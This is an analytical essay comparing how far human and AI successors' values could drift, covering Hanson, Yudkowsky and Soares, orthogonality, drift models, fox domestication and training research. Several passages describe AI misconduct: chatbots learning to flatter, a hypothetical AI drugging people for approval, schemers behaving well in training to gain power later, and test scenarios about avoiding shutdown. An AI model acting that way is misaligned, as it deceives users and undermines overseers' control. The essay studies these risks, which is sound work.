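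Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's account supports Hanson. They argue that human morality also depended on accidents of culture, and they credit Christian universalism with a large part in ending most slavery. They add that nobody has really tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion. If universal concern for others is that precarious in humans, whose brains are already capable of it, our descendants could lose it too. Inheriting that capacity might make the concern easier to recover, but wouldn't prevent its loss.

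How tightly the brain limits values is therefore an open question. In an online exchange about Hanson's views, one participant wrote that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard constraints. A hard constraint would shrink the range of values the human lineage could reach, while a bias would leave that range unchanged but make some values in it much more likely than others.

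A made-up example shows how large the gap between two ranges can become if there are hard constraints. Suppose that 30 independent features describe an agent's values, such as how much it cares about novelty or about strangers, and that each runs from 0 to 1. An AI lineage can reach the whole range of every feature, while a human lineage can reach only half of each. The human share of the space is then

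(1/2)³⁰ = 1/1,073,741,824,

or about one part in a billion. This figure measures volume and not likelihood. If engineers chose an AI system's values by picking a point at random, the chance of landing in the human part would be about one in a billion. If their training methods put nine systems out of ten inside it, the chance would be 90 per cent, and the human part would be exactly as small as before.

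Even the volume depends heavily on the assumptions. If a human lineage could reach nine-tenths of each range instead of half, its share would rise to about 4 per cent. If the features varied together, so that minds which cared about novelty usually cared about strangers too, there would in effect be fewer than 30 independent features. Nobody knows the real figures, so the example supports "vastly wider" only for someone who already thinks biology rules out a good part of many separate ranges.

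### Soares's ranking of futures

In a 2022 essay, Soares considered how good the future would be under different kinds of mind. He wrote that, as a transhumanist, he wants humanity's children to have values that would baffle him, as children have always baffled their parents. He would also like people to build conscious minds in silicon and befriend them, and he expects the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien. So Hanson can't dismiss his fear of AI as just a wish for the future to stay familiar.

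Soares judges these futures by what he calls cosmopolitan value, concern for very different beings and pleasure in their variety. He imagines trading with intelligent ants that would murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses if no treaty prevented it, and he thinks humans could be fond of them anyway. But he regards cosmopolitanism as a human value with definite content, so someone who holds it can welcome the ants and still object to a process that turns galaxies into something pointless.

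By that standard he puts a random alien species well below humans, and misaligned AI well below the aliens. Misaligned AI here means a superintelligence whose goals differ from what people would ideally want. He sorted the possible outcomes into seven grades and gave rough odds for each. For humans who never build superintelligence or greatly amplify their own intelligence, and whom no aliens disturb, his odds convert to these percentages:

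| Outcome | Rough meaning | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Loses at least 5% of the potential value, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives of the kind people had in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
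| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Near 0 |

He expected misaligned AI to produce, by default, "a wasteland of molecular squiggles", a universe full of tiny shapes with nobody there to see them. He gave this as his example of the "unconscious meh" grade.

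He was less sure about aliens. He expected most of their futures to be "pretty good" or "meh", with few extremely good or extremely bad ones. Much depended on whether the aliens were conscious. He put the odds that many advanced species are conscious, rather than few, at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and thought there was about a one in four chance that he was making a huge mistake in his thinking on the subject. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

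Humans without superintelligence do much worse in Soares's estimates if aliens can interfere. He thought there was a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that humans keep control. Multiplying that by the chances in the table gives humans about a 16 per cent chance of reaching either kind of utopia by their own efforts, compared with 82 per cent if nobody interferes. The drop comes from military weakness, so it is not evidence that human values would go bad.

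Soares ranked aliens above AI partly because he thought the side effects of evolution were more likely to overlap with what humans care about than the side effects of training a system to be as clever as possible, as soon as possible. Evolution rewards creatures for leaving descendants over many generations, and many species will have had to live in societies along the way. He didn't think developers could get the same result by rewarding AI systems for multiplying in a pen, because the systems would still have a very different architecture and the pen would differ from nature in many ways.

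Overlap with human values could also make things worse, because a mind that cares about some of the same things as we do, such as suffering, is more likely to produce a lot of them, whether they are good or bad. Soares considered this and guessed that overlap would help on balance. His low opinion of AI futures rests partly on his doubt that AIs would be conscious. He was about 90 per cent confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious. He wrote that if consciousness turned out to be a common by-product of intelligence, he could imagine more cases in which misaligned AI led to something good.

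Soares called all these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, so they are best read as a record of what he believed. The table also has no row for strongly modified posthumans, who are half of the comparison with AI successors. One row covers humans who never greatly enhance themselves, and another covers humans with superintelligence who have learned to direct it at what they would ideally want. Descendants who spent a hundred thousand years rewriting their own brains without that kind of guidance would fit neither row. Soares's reasoning suggests that they would do better than random aliens, since they would start from human values as well as an evolutionary past, but he gave no figure for how much of that advantage would survive.

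### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were emphasizing the variety of possible minds less and how companies make AI systems more. Developers begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. An automatic process then repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to growing a plant, since a gardener can supply soil and water without knowing much about DNA. Developers can see that the model behaves better without knowing what in the weights caused the improvement.

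In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain what might go wrong. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted to pass on its genes could store nuts as part of a plan. But that takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before they had one. A slight urge to hide nuts was much easier for evolution to produce, and it worked. So squirrels ended up wanting to hoard nuts, although selection had favoured them for surviving and reproducing.

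Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to work in a similar way, because it strengthens whatever improves the measured behaviour soonest. They think this helps explain why some chatbots flatter their users, even users who are losing touch with reality. A developer wants a system that does people good, but rewards it when people approve of its answers. In most conversations, a wish to help and a wish for approval would both earn high scores, so the training data don't clearly distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe current models have mostly learned to seek approval.

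Such a difference can stay small until the agent has more options. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which caused little trouble before Oreos and Doritos existed. An AI system that wanted approval might behave well while people could withhold it. If it gained more power, it might find that it could get approval more reliably by drugging them.

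Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the results of such a process must be worthless. They regard love and friendship as by-products of evolution, which was pushing our ancestors towards something else, and they treasure them anyway. Human descendants would inherit those by-products, at least at first. An AI system would have its own by-products from a different process, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect them to match ours. This difference is their best answer to Hanson's charge that the argument proves too much. Parents who chose embryos for good behaviour might also get an unintended trait, perhaps timidity, but in a child who was otherwise human.

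*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that even a system that cared a little about people could easily care in the wrong way. Its example is an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". Such an AI might grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for everyone to die. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Humans rarely think of these readings because they are used to dealing with other humans, with whom they share what the piece calls an "enormous reef of values". Whether a near miss would be so bad depends on how fragile value is, and some people who accept the rest of the argument think a near miss would be good enough.

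Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is narrower than the one about mind design space. Their book's central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They say that getting AI systems to want the right things doesn't seem impossible in theory, and that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries might manage it. So they think the problem is that people don't yet know how to give AI systems the goals they intend, not that any artificial mind must end up far from human values.

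### From possible goals to the goals people build

A wide range of possible goals makes AI successors different in kind only if AI development could produce goals from across that range. Bostrom writes that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and he lists ways to predict a superintelligence's goals despite this. If its designers are competent, it will have the goals they intended. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them.

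A company that could in principle build any mind on Yudkowsky's map has little reason to fear the size of that space if its method reliably produces roughly human values. It has much more reason if its method produces a different goal every time and nobody can predict which. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this point about an AI that tortures simulated people. The reader argued that the odds of someone making one have almost nothing to do with how much of the space such machines fill, because somebody would have to choose to build it or make a small mistake while aiming for something friendly.

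Yudkowsky and Soares supply the missing premise with their account of training, in which real developers resemble the second company. Another candidate comes from Bostrom's paper, where he thought an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable expectation in 2012, when people mostly imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine. Companies now train their most capable models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is why, as Lantz paraphrases Aaronson, models can "understand" our values, for some definition of understanding. This change weakens the case for expecting simple goals, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which allows a system to understand human values perfectly and not hold them.

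The comparison also depends on human descendants, who might settle on bad values even if their range of possible values is narrower. One of Hanson's readers defended the claim that AI has the wider range by saying that people can come to believe they are Jesus but hardly ever that they are the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas a digital mind could believe either. In the same discussion, someone replied that the values human minds can come up with are already terrifying enough.

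Hanson suggested to Aaronson a way to frame the disagreement that doesn't depend on the size of the space. They had been discussing a novel in which Plato visits the present and quickly adopts modern views about women and race. Aaronson thought that even if this was too quick, our world might seem ordinary to Plato after ten years here. Hanson replied that many people would expect Plato to adapt only because he is human. He said one could divide the space of minds into a part where minds that start far apart converge with enough experience and a part where they drift at random. People would then fear AI more than human descendants because they believe the descendants will stay in the first part and AI systems won't. Hanson doubts this because he thinks AI systems will start on the same path as us. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that has learned to talk as we do may never have been on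 that path.

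## How far a human line of descent could move

Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far human values can drift, while his critics think a brain inherited from human ancestors would keep descendants' values within some range. The only direct evidence comes from history. People have almost completely changed how they live at least twice, when foragers became farmers and when farming societies became industrial. Both changes altered what people praised and punished, and what they expected of their children.

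### What the historical record measures

In the conversations that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson explained these changes by selection. When the environment changed, different cultures succeeded, and "forager values" gave way to "farmer values". Growing wealth in the past few centuries then relaxed the pressures that had made people live like farmers, and people partly returned to forager values. Hanson thinks people today are extreme farmers at work, where they accept hierarchy and obey orders, and foragers at home, where they prefer democracy, travel, art and promiscuity.

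This account fits poorly with his claim about limits. A population whose values drift freely has no reason to return to old ones when a pressure lifts. If people did go back after thousands of years of farming, something in them probably still favoured the older way of life. Wealth might also have given them new reasons to adopt similar habits, so the return is only suggestive evidence of a lasting preference.

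*Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* points out that large surveys of values start only in the 1970s. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people, in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once, to the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages were spread. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether obedience is important in children.

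Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. So attitudes can move a long way within about four decades. But the study compares living cultures, so it can't measure how far any of them has moved from its distant ancestors.

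For earlier periods, researchers have to rely on what people left behind. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* describes a method for measuring preferences from old texts. It reports that plays expressed more concern for others in the years before the English and French revolutions, and that living standards predicted the rise. *Twentieth century morality* tracked the use of moral words from 1900 to 2007. Their use declined overall but recovered strongly after about 1980, and different kinds of moral concern rose and fell separately. But how often writers use moral words is a poor guide to what people want.

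None of these methods separates a change in what people want for its own sake from a change in their circumstances or beliefs. A parent might tell a survey that obedience matters because they need the child's help on a farm, believe that God commands obedience, or want obedience for its own sake. If the family moves to a city and the parent stops caring about obedience, the parent's underlying value has changed only in the last case.

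Circumstances seem to explain a good deal about people's values. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar income per head have held similar values over the past 40 years. But values may also affect wealth. *Cultures and Persons* describes work by the political scientist Christian Welzel on "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience. Across 49 nations, increases in wealth predicted increases in these values, and vice versa.

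### Would people from the past accept the present?

If most historical change was in means and beliefs, people from the past should accept much of the present once they understood it. Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock, see a lot of good in our world and come to reject slavery.

Hanson wanted to set aside gains in power, such as longer lives and better houses, and look only at values and attitudes. Mowshowitz asked him which changes people from the past would still reject. According to Lantz, Hanson's list was roughly this:

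- People no longer worship the old gods or respect their family lineages.
- They treat elders with less respect and talk back to authority.
- They are more self-indulgent and promiscuous, and care more about romance than about devotion to family.
- They command and destroy nature on a great scale.

Mowshowitz answered that most items on the list had to do with keeping a society prosperous and orderly. Someone like his worshipper of Apollo could therefore drop the old rules after learning that conditions had changed. Hanson asked whether Mowshowitz wanted to keep the features that suit their environment or just the ones he liked.

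Mowshowitz could be right about function and Hanson right that people don't see their attitudes as practical, because a practice can have a function its followers don't know or care about. Perhaps respect for elders spread because it kept farming villages stable. A villager might still want to honour his father for its own sake, and learning the function wouldn't end that wish, just as parents don't stop loving their children when they learn why evolution favoured parental love. Mowshowitz needs to show that ancient people held these attitudes as means, not just that the attitudes were useful. His description fits worship in exchange for good harvests fairly well, and loyalty to a family line less well.

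Carlsmith suspects that Mowshowitz is closer to right, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this directly. Even Aaronson's example of Plato living among us for ten years wouldn't settle the matter, because people get used to things. Hanson himself suggested that, given enough time, people might come to approve of most strange futures. To tell persuasion from habit, one would have to send visitors in both directions. If Plato came to accept modern views about women after ten years here, while a modern visitor to Athens still held them after ten years there, that would suggest that reflection favours the modern view. If each visitor adopted the hosts' opinions, both had probably just adapted.

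Researchers could run weaker versions of this test on living people. They could compare migrants who moved from traditional to liberal societies with migrants who went the other way. They could also check whether a country's attitudes changed because individuals changed their minds or because younger people with different views replaced older ones. If individuals did change their minds, it would help to know whether they had encountered a new argument or only a new way of life.

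Jackson and Medvedev's results are slight evidence against easy agreement, since national values diverged during decades in which it became much easier to learn how other people live. But watching foreign television is very different from careful reflection, so the results are weak evidence about what Aristotle would have concluded after a long argument.

### Changes that nobody chose

Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a view between Hanson's and that of Hanson's critics. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share them. He writes that AI is a natural focus for anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values. When a reader asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, he replied that they certainly would not.

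Garfinkel also thinks that humanity has never really controlled its future. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery, disease and stricter hierarchies would spread. As long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial, in his view, no generation gets to choose what comes later. He treats whether the outcome will be bad as a separate question. AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers, even if people had no more choice about farming than they have about AI.

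On his account, new technology drove the move to farming by changing which kinds of society could form and survive, and to a significant degree values followed. People didn't settle down because they had grown fonder of inequality or of staying in one place. He guesses that without technological or economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Hanson assumes in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that culture has kept pace with technology, which fits this explanation well and suggests that values might stabilize if technology ever does.

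A reader objected that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite their similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such accidents of culture can be important and lasting, and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He still thinks technology has mattered more over very long periods, but he allows that random drift might matter more if selection pressures become much weaker.

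Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which Garfinkel supervised, develops the point about choice. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming, which produced more food than foraging from the same land. Farming societies could therefore support more people, and they tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Foragers gradually had to migrate, die or take up farming, even though early farmers had more disease and were worse fed than foragers. A band that preferred foraging could not protect that way of life just by refusing to farm.

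Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines a world run by digital minds, some of which could be brain emulations and so belong to the human line. Minds that enjoyed their work more, or feared failure more, might do better and make more copies of themselves. Motives that didn't help would gradually disappear, as the feet of whales' ancestors did. In an extreme version he takes from Bostrom, the minds lose conscious experience because it brings no economic advantage.

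In another of Assadi's examples, settlers spread through space, and those who use resources for anything except reproducing and claiming more territory lose ground to those who don't. A line that began with ordinary humans could end up wanting little besides more copies of itself. An evolutionary setting might promote a civilisation devoted to its own reproduction, unlike the paperclip civilisation, which Hanson dismissed because no such setting would promote it.

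Assadi names three conditions that might prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- States could reach the same result through strong agreements with one another.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, it is at least as probable as all three failing to appear. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular figure. As an invented example, someone who gave each condition an even chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get a minimum of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent.

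Assadi also describes ways drift might stop. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, so leaders who never aged could keep the same values in power indefinitely. AI systems that did most of the work and enforced the laws could preserve detailed information about values, and people could reset any system whose goals began to change. Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans decided on the goals. He also considers whether moral views might converge because people learn more about the facts or because there are objective moral truths to discover, and change of that sort would not be drift.

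Assadi thinks modern life may lead people to underrate competition. Average incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that bring no competitive advantage, and technology changes too quickly for selection among institutions to finish at any one level of technology. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection may have much more time to act.

### A simple model of drift

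A simple mathematical model illustrates how much depends on whether anything pulls values back, although nobody has measured human values in the units it uses. In the model, a population's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, and each generation moves the point one unit in a random direction. The typical distance from the start is √*n* units after *n* generations, or 100 units after 10,000 generations (about 250,000 years).

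Now suppose that human biology favours one particular point, where the lineage starts. Each generation moves 1 per cent of the way back towards this centre and then takes its random step. If D is the typical distance from the centre, then

new D² = (0.99)² × old D² + 1.

The distance stops growing when D² = 1/(1 − 0.9801), which is about 50, so D levels off at about 7 units. The lineage gets very close to this limit within 200 generations. With no pull, it would typically be 7 units away after only 50 generations and would keep going. The strength of the pull makes a large difference:

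| Pull towards the centre per generation | Typical distance after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 100 units |
| 0.1% | 22 units |
| 1% | 7 units |
| 10% | 2.3 units |

In this model, biology is a bias rather than a hard constraint, so the lineage can go beyond 7 units but will very rarely go far beyond.

Garfinkel's claim about technology also requires that what biology favours depends on how people live. The arrival of farming would then move the centre towards which biology pulls values. If each generation closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap, a lineage gets halfway to a new centre in about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. A large change in values since the Stone Age is therefore weak evidence for free drift, because people might have stayed close to a centre that was moving.

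Researchers could also use the model to look for a pull by comparing two populations that separated long ago but live in similar ways. If both drift freely, the typical gap between them should grow from about 14 units after 100 generations to about 63 after 2,000. With a 1 per cent pull, the gap should be about 9 units after 100 generations and only 10 after 2,000. Real populations trade, migrate and copy one another, which would blur the result, and researchers would first need a measure of values that worked equally well in both populations.

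### How quickly inherited temperament can change

The model keeps human biology fixed, but selection can change inherited motives too. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959. Trut (1999), who continued the experiment after his death, describes it in *Early Canid Domestication*. It began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Staff tested the pups every month by offering them food and trying to stroke them. In later years they usually let only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed.

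The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their time with people, so that any lasting change would come from inheritance. They also crossed foxes that behaved differently, gave newborns to other mothers and transplanted embryos. From these studies they concluded that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to people.

In the sixth generation the team had to add a new category, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These made up 2 per cent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share rose to 18 per cent by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog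 and chinchilla* describes a later comparison in which foxes from a selected line had less fear of people and less of the stress hormone cortisol than ordinary farm foxes. Hybrids fell in between, as one would expect if the difference was inherited, though each group had fewer than 20 animals.

The tame foxes seem to want human company for its own sake, so Belyaev's experiment produced something fairly close to a change in values. Thirty-five human generations would take about 900 years, a short time compared with the hundred thousand years available to posthuman descendants. No human society has controlled reproduction as strictly as Belyaev did, but choosing or editing embryos could change inherited traits without stopping most people from having children.

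Belyaev started with farmed foxes, not wild ones. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and the animals were already unusually friendly. They argue that the rapid change came from selection on genetic variation already in the population. In a study that began with nervous dogs, behaviour changed within three generations. When Belyaev tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity and the experiment ended.

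Selection on existing variation can still take a population beyond anything its founders showed, which is why Trut's team needed the new category. But in these foxes, selection changed the strength and timing of ordinary fox motives. Domesticated pups, for example, first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for other foxes. The experiment shows that inherited motives can shift quickly, but it gives little reason to think breeding could produce arbitrary motives.

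That limit may not protect much of what people care about. The LessWrong post *What's your p(weird)?* estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of people are sociopaths. If part of that trait is heritable, selection could produce a population with very little concern for others, using only motives that some living people already have. The minds that human descendants could have may be a tiny part of the space of possible minds and still include some very bad ones.

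### Descendants who edit themselves

*What's your p(weird)?* argues that technology will soon remove whatever has kept human values in place. Until now, the genetic part of those values has been nearly uniform and constant, while culture has varied. Genetic engineering could change the genetic part permanently, with no built-in tendency for it to return. In the model above, this would remove the pull. If that happened after 1,000 generations, the typical distance at generation 10,000 would be √(50 + 9,000), or about 95 units, compared with 100 units if there had never been a pull.

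According to the post, people will probably begin with changes many of us would welcome, such as getting rid of sociopathy and the tendency to dehumanise enemies. The post assumes that superintelligent AI helps them and wants whatever they want. But the society the AI helps to build also changes what people want, and their new wishes then direct the AI. The post compares this to a self-driving car that steers whichever way a weathervane on its front points.

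Each step could look reasonable to the people taking it. Parents might remove jealousy from their children. The children, never having felt jealous, might see less point in exclusive love and weaken the attachments that go with it. Their own children might then see no reason to keep grief. Each generation would approve of the next change, even on reflection, but the first parents might be appalled by their great-grandchildren. The post guesses that there is a roughly 50 per cent chance of humanity changing beyond recognition in a way like this, and raises the possibility that its argument has overlooked something that would pull values back.

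One reader argued that a rational agent that learns new facts should change only its means, not its final values. A superintelligent AI that really served human values would foresee the drift in values and prevent it, if necessary by blocking the creation of future superintelligences and switching itself off. Another reader found it hard to see what would keep values changing once people had resolved the inconsistencies in their moral views.

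These objections work best for agents who know what their final values are. Hanson and Grace agreed that people often can't tell which of their wants are final, and someone who can't tell might edit away a final value, thinking it was only a means. A superintelligent adviser might help, but it would first have to work out what the person values, and the person's uncertainty makes that harder.

Suppose that posthumans do edit themselves carefully, using the values they already hold. How far their values drift then depends largely on what they use for comparison. If each generation compares its children only with itself, careful editing might shrink the random step from one unit to a tenth of a unit. The typical distance after 10,000 generations would then be 10 units, not far above the 7 units that a 1 per cent biological pull allows, but it would keep growing. If each generation instead checked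 itself against a lasting record of human values and corrected any differences, it would restore a pull toward those values, perhaps a stronger one than biology supplied.

Such a record could preserve mistakes that its makers would have corrected with more thought. An Athenian record that treated slavery as natural, for example, might have kept later generations from abolishing it. *What's your p(weird)?* therefore proposes a middle course between freezing present values and letting them drift. It suggests tying future changes in some way to the genetic values that nearly all humans now share, but it does not say how. A group that honoured the record might also lose out to groups that edited themselves for advantage.

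If posthumans can rewrite any part of their motives, biology no longer makes the human range permanently narrower than the AI range, and the critics' argument from range becomes much weaker. The critics can still reply that the first people to edit themselves will be human and have human reasons for their changes, so their descendants are likely to keep some human values for a long time. That reply is about a lineage's starting point and likely paths, and an AI lineage also has a starting point, set by training.

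## Which values AI training actually produces

Aaronson objected to Hanson's talk of random points in a space of values, arguing that only the AI systems people are likely to build matter. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson replied that we need to find out both which values AI systems have when people create them and what happens to those values over a long period of growth. Researchers can now study the first question experimentally by comparing copies of a model from different stages of its training. The second is much harder to study.

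### Counting goals and weighting them

Aaronson was asking for a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. Equal weights look like the neutral choice. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain why they aren't. Fit an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method:

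- Joining two random points on the circle gives a chance of 1/3.
- Picking a random point along a radius, and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Picking a random point inside the circle, and drawing the line that has this point as its middle, gives 1/4.

The phrase "a random AI goal" is ambiguous even if every option is treated as equally likely, because there are different ways to count the options. One person might count goals by the sentences that describe them and another by the network weights that would produce them, and the share of goals that are friendly to humans could be very different in the two counts.

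Counting arguments usually omit this step. Carlsmith set out a well-known one in *Scheming AIs*, a report about systems that might behave well in training to gain power they could later use for their own ends. A model that honestly wants to do what its trainers reward needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than honest models, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

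Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. One experiment they cite used only 992 training examples. Almost every assignment that fits those examples is wrong on nearly all other pairs, so the counting argument implies that the network should fail on new problems. But networks trained on this task do learn to solve new problems.

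Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad solutions. Goldstein's team deliberately looked for networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, and found plenty, often very close to the good ones. Ordinary training avoided them and produced a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Training evidently has a strong bias towards some solutions, which a simple count of solutions ignores. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

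In the best reply, several readers of the essay agreed that a counting argument should not weight all goals equally, but argued that a sensible one weights each goal by its simplicity. A rule for adding is far shorter than a table of 100 million answers, so this weighting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But the simplest goal that fits the training data need not be the one the designers intended. One reader also argued that once a system understands that it is in training, almost every goal fits the data, since the best way to pursue any of them is to give the right answers for now. A network that adds numbers has no such understanding, so its success is weak evidence about the goals of a system that does.

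The reply refutes Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent, but it does not show that the original argument is sound, because the conclusion still depends on which goals training favours.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose 1,000 goals would each earn a system high scores in training. Ten are close to human values, one is to please whatever grades the system, and the other 989 are strange.

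| How training weights the goals | Close to human values | Pleasing the grader | Something strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Each humanlike goal is 500 times as likely as a strange one | 83.5% | 0.02% | 16.5% |
| The same, but pleasing the grader is 5,000 times as likely as a strange goal | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |

Every row has the same list of goals. In the last row, the main danger comes from a single wrong goal that training happens to make likely, and the large number of strange goals hardly matters.

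The debate under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* reached a similar point. One reader thought that only a vanishing fraction of all possible superintelligent networks would be friendly. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection produced legs fairly easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that produces harmlessness as reliably. The reader gave a random network almost no chance of being friendly, but raised this to about 20 per cent for a network built on human text and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The reader called these the first numbers that came to mind, so they show only how much of the disagreement is about training.

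### What a model takes from human text

Companies build large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Predicting this writing well requires some grasp of what people admire, resent and find funny. In post-training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Both stages push the model's conduct towards something people recognise and approve of. Hanson expects early AI systems to resemble us, and this training is a more specific mechanism for that than commercial pressure.

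Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the strongest claim for this kind of inheritance, that a language model's values derive mostly from those of the people whose texts it learned from. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong", because that is how people write. Heylighen thinks models produce longer plans in the same way. A model that designs a paperclip factory chooses each step because it is a plausible next step by human standards, so he puts the chance of its proposing human flesh as a raw material at zero.

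Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together. His evidence is about which minds one method tends to produce, while Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

Heylighen also denies that these models want anything the way animals do. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution gave them hunger, pain and fear as rough guides to what helps or harms them. A language model has no such need, so in his terms it has "acquired preferences" but lacks "inherent values". If he is right, current models resemble us in what they say and choose, but hardly have values in the sense used here, since they want nothing for its own sake.

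Heylighen's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. He thinks it very unlikely that the training texts contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and trial reports are full of them. A model that predicts such texts well has to be able to continue both a murderer's speech and a judge's. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model the ability to imitate many human characters, and its behavior depends heavily on which of them it ends up playing.

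Models don't play all of these characters equally well. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave three models about 1,200 personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had assigned values, such as a traditional or secular outlook, and discussed topics like farm water limits and retirement ages with other personas, in about 4,000 conversations overall. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted away from them later. The study measures role-play, so it isn't evidence of the models' own values. But it suggests that "human values" is too loose a description of what the models have learned, because they reproduce some human outlooks much more faithfully than others.

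### What a model reads about AI

People have also written a lot about AI, including films about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI might deceive people. A model that has learned to play "an AI assistant" may use this material to work out how such a character behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data.

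The researchers compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the third and fourth on ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

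The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

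| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
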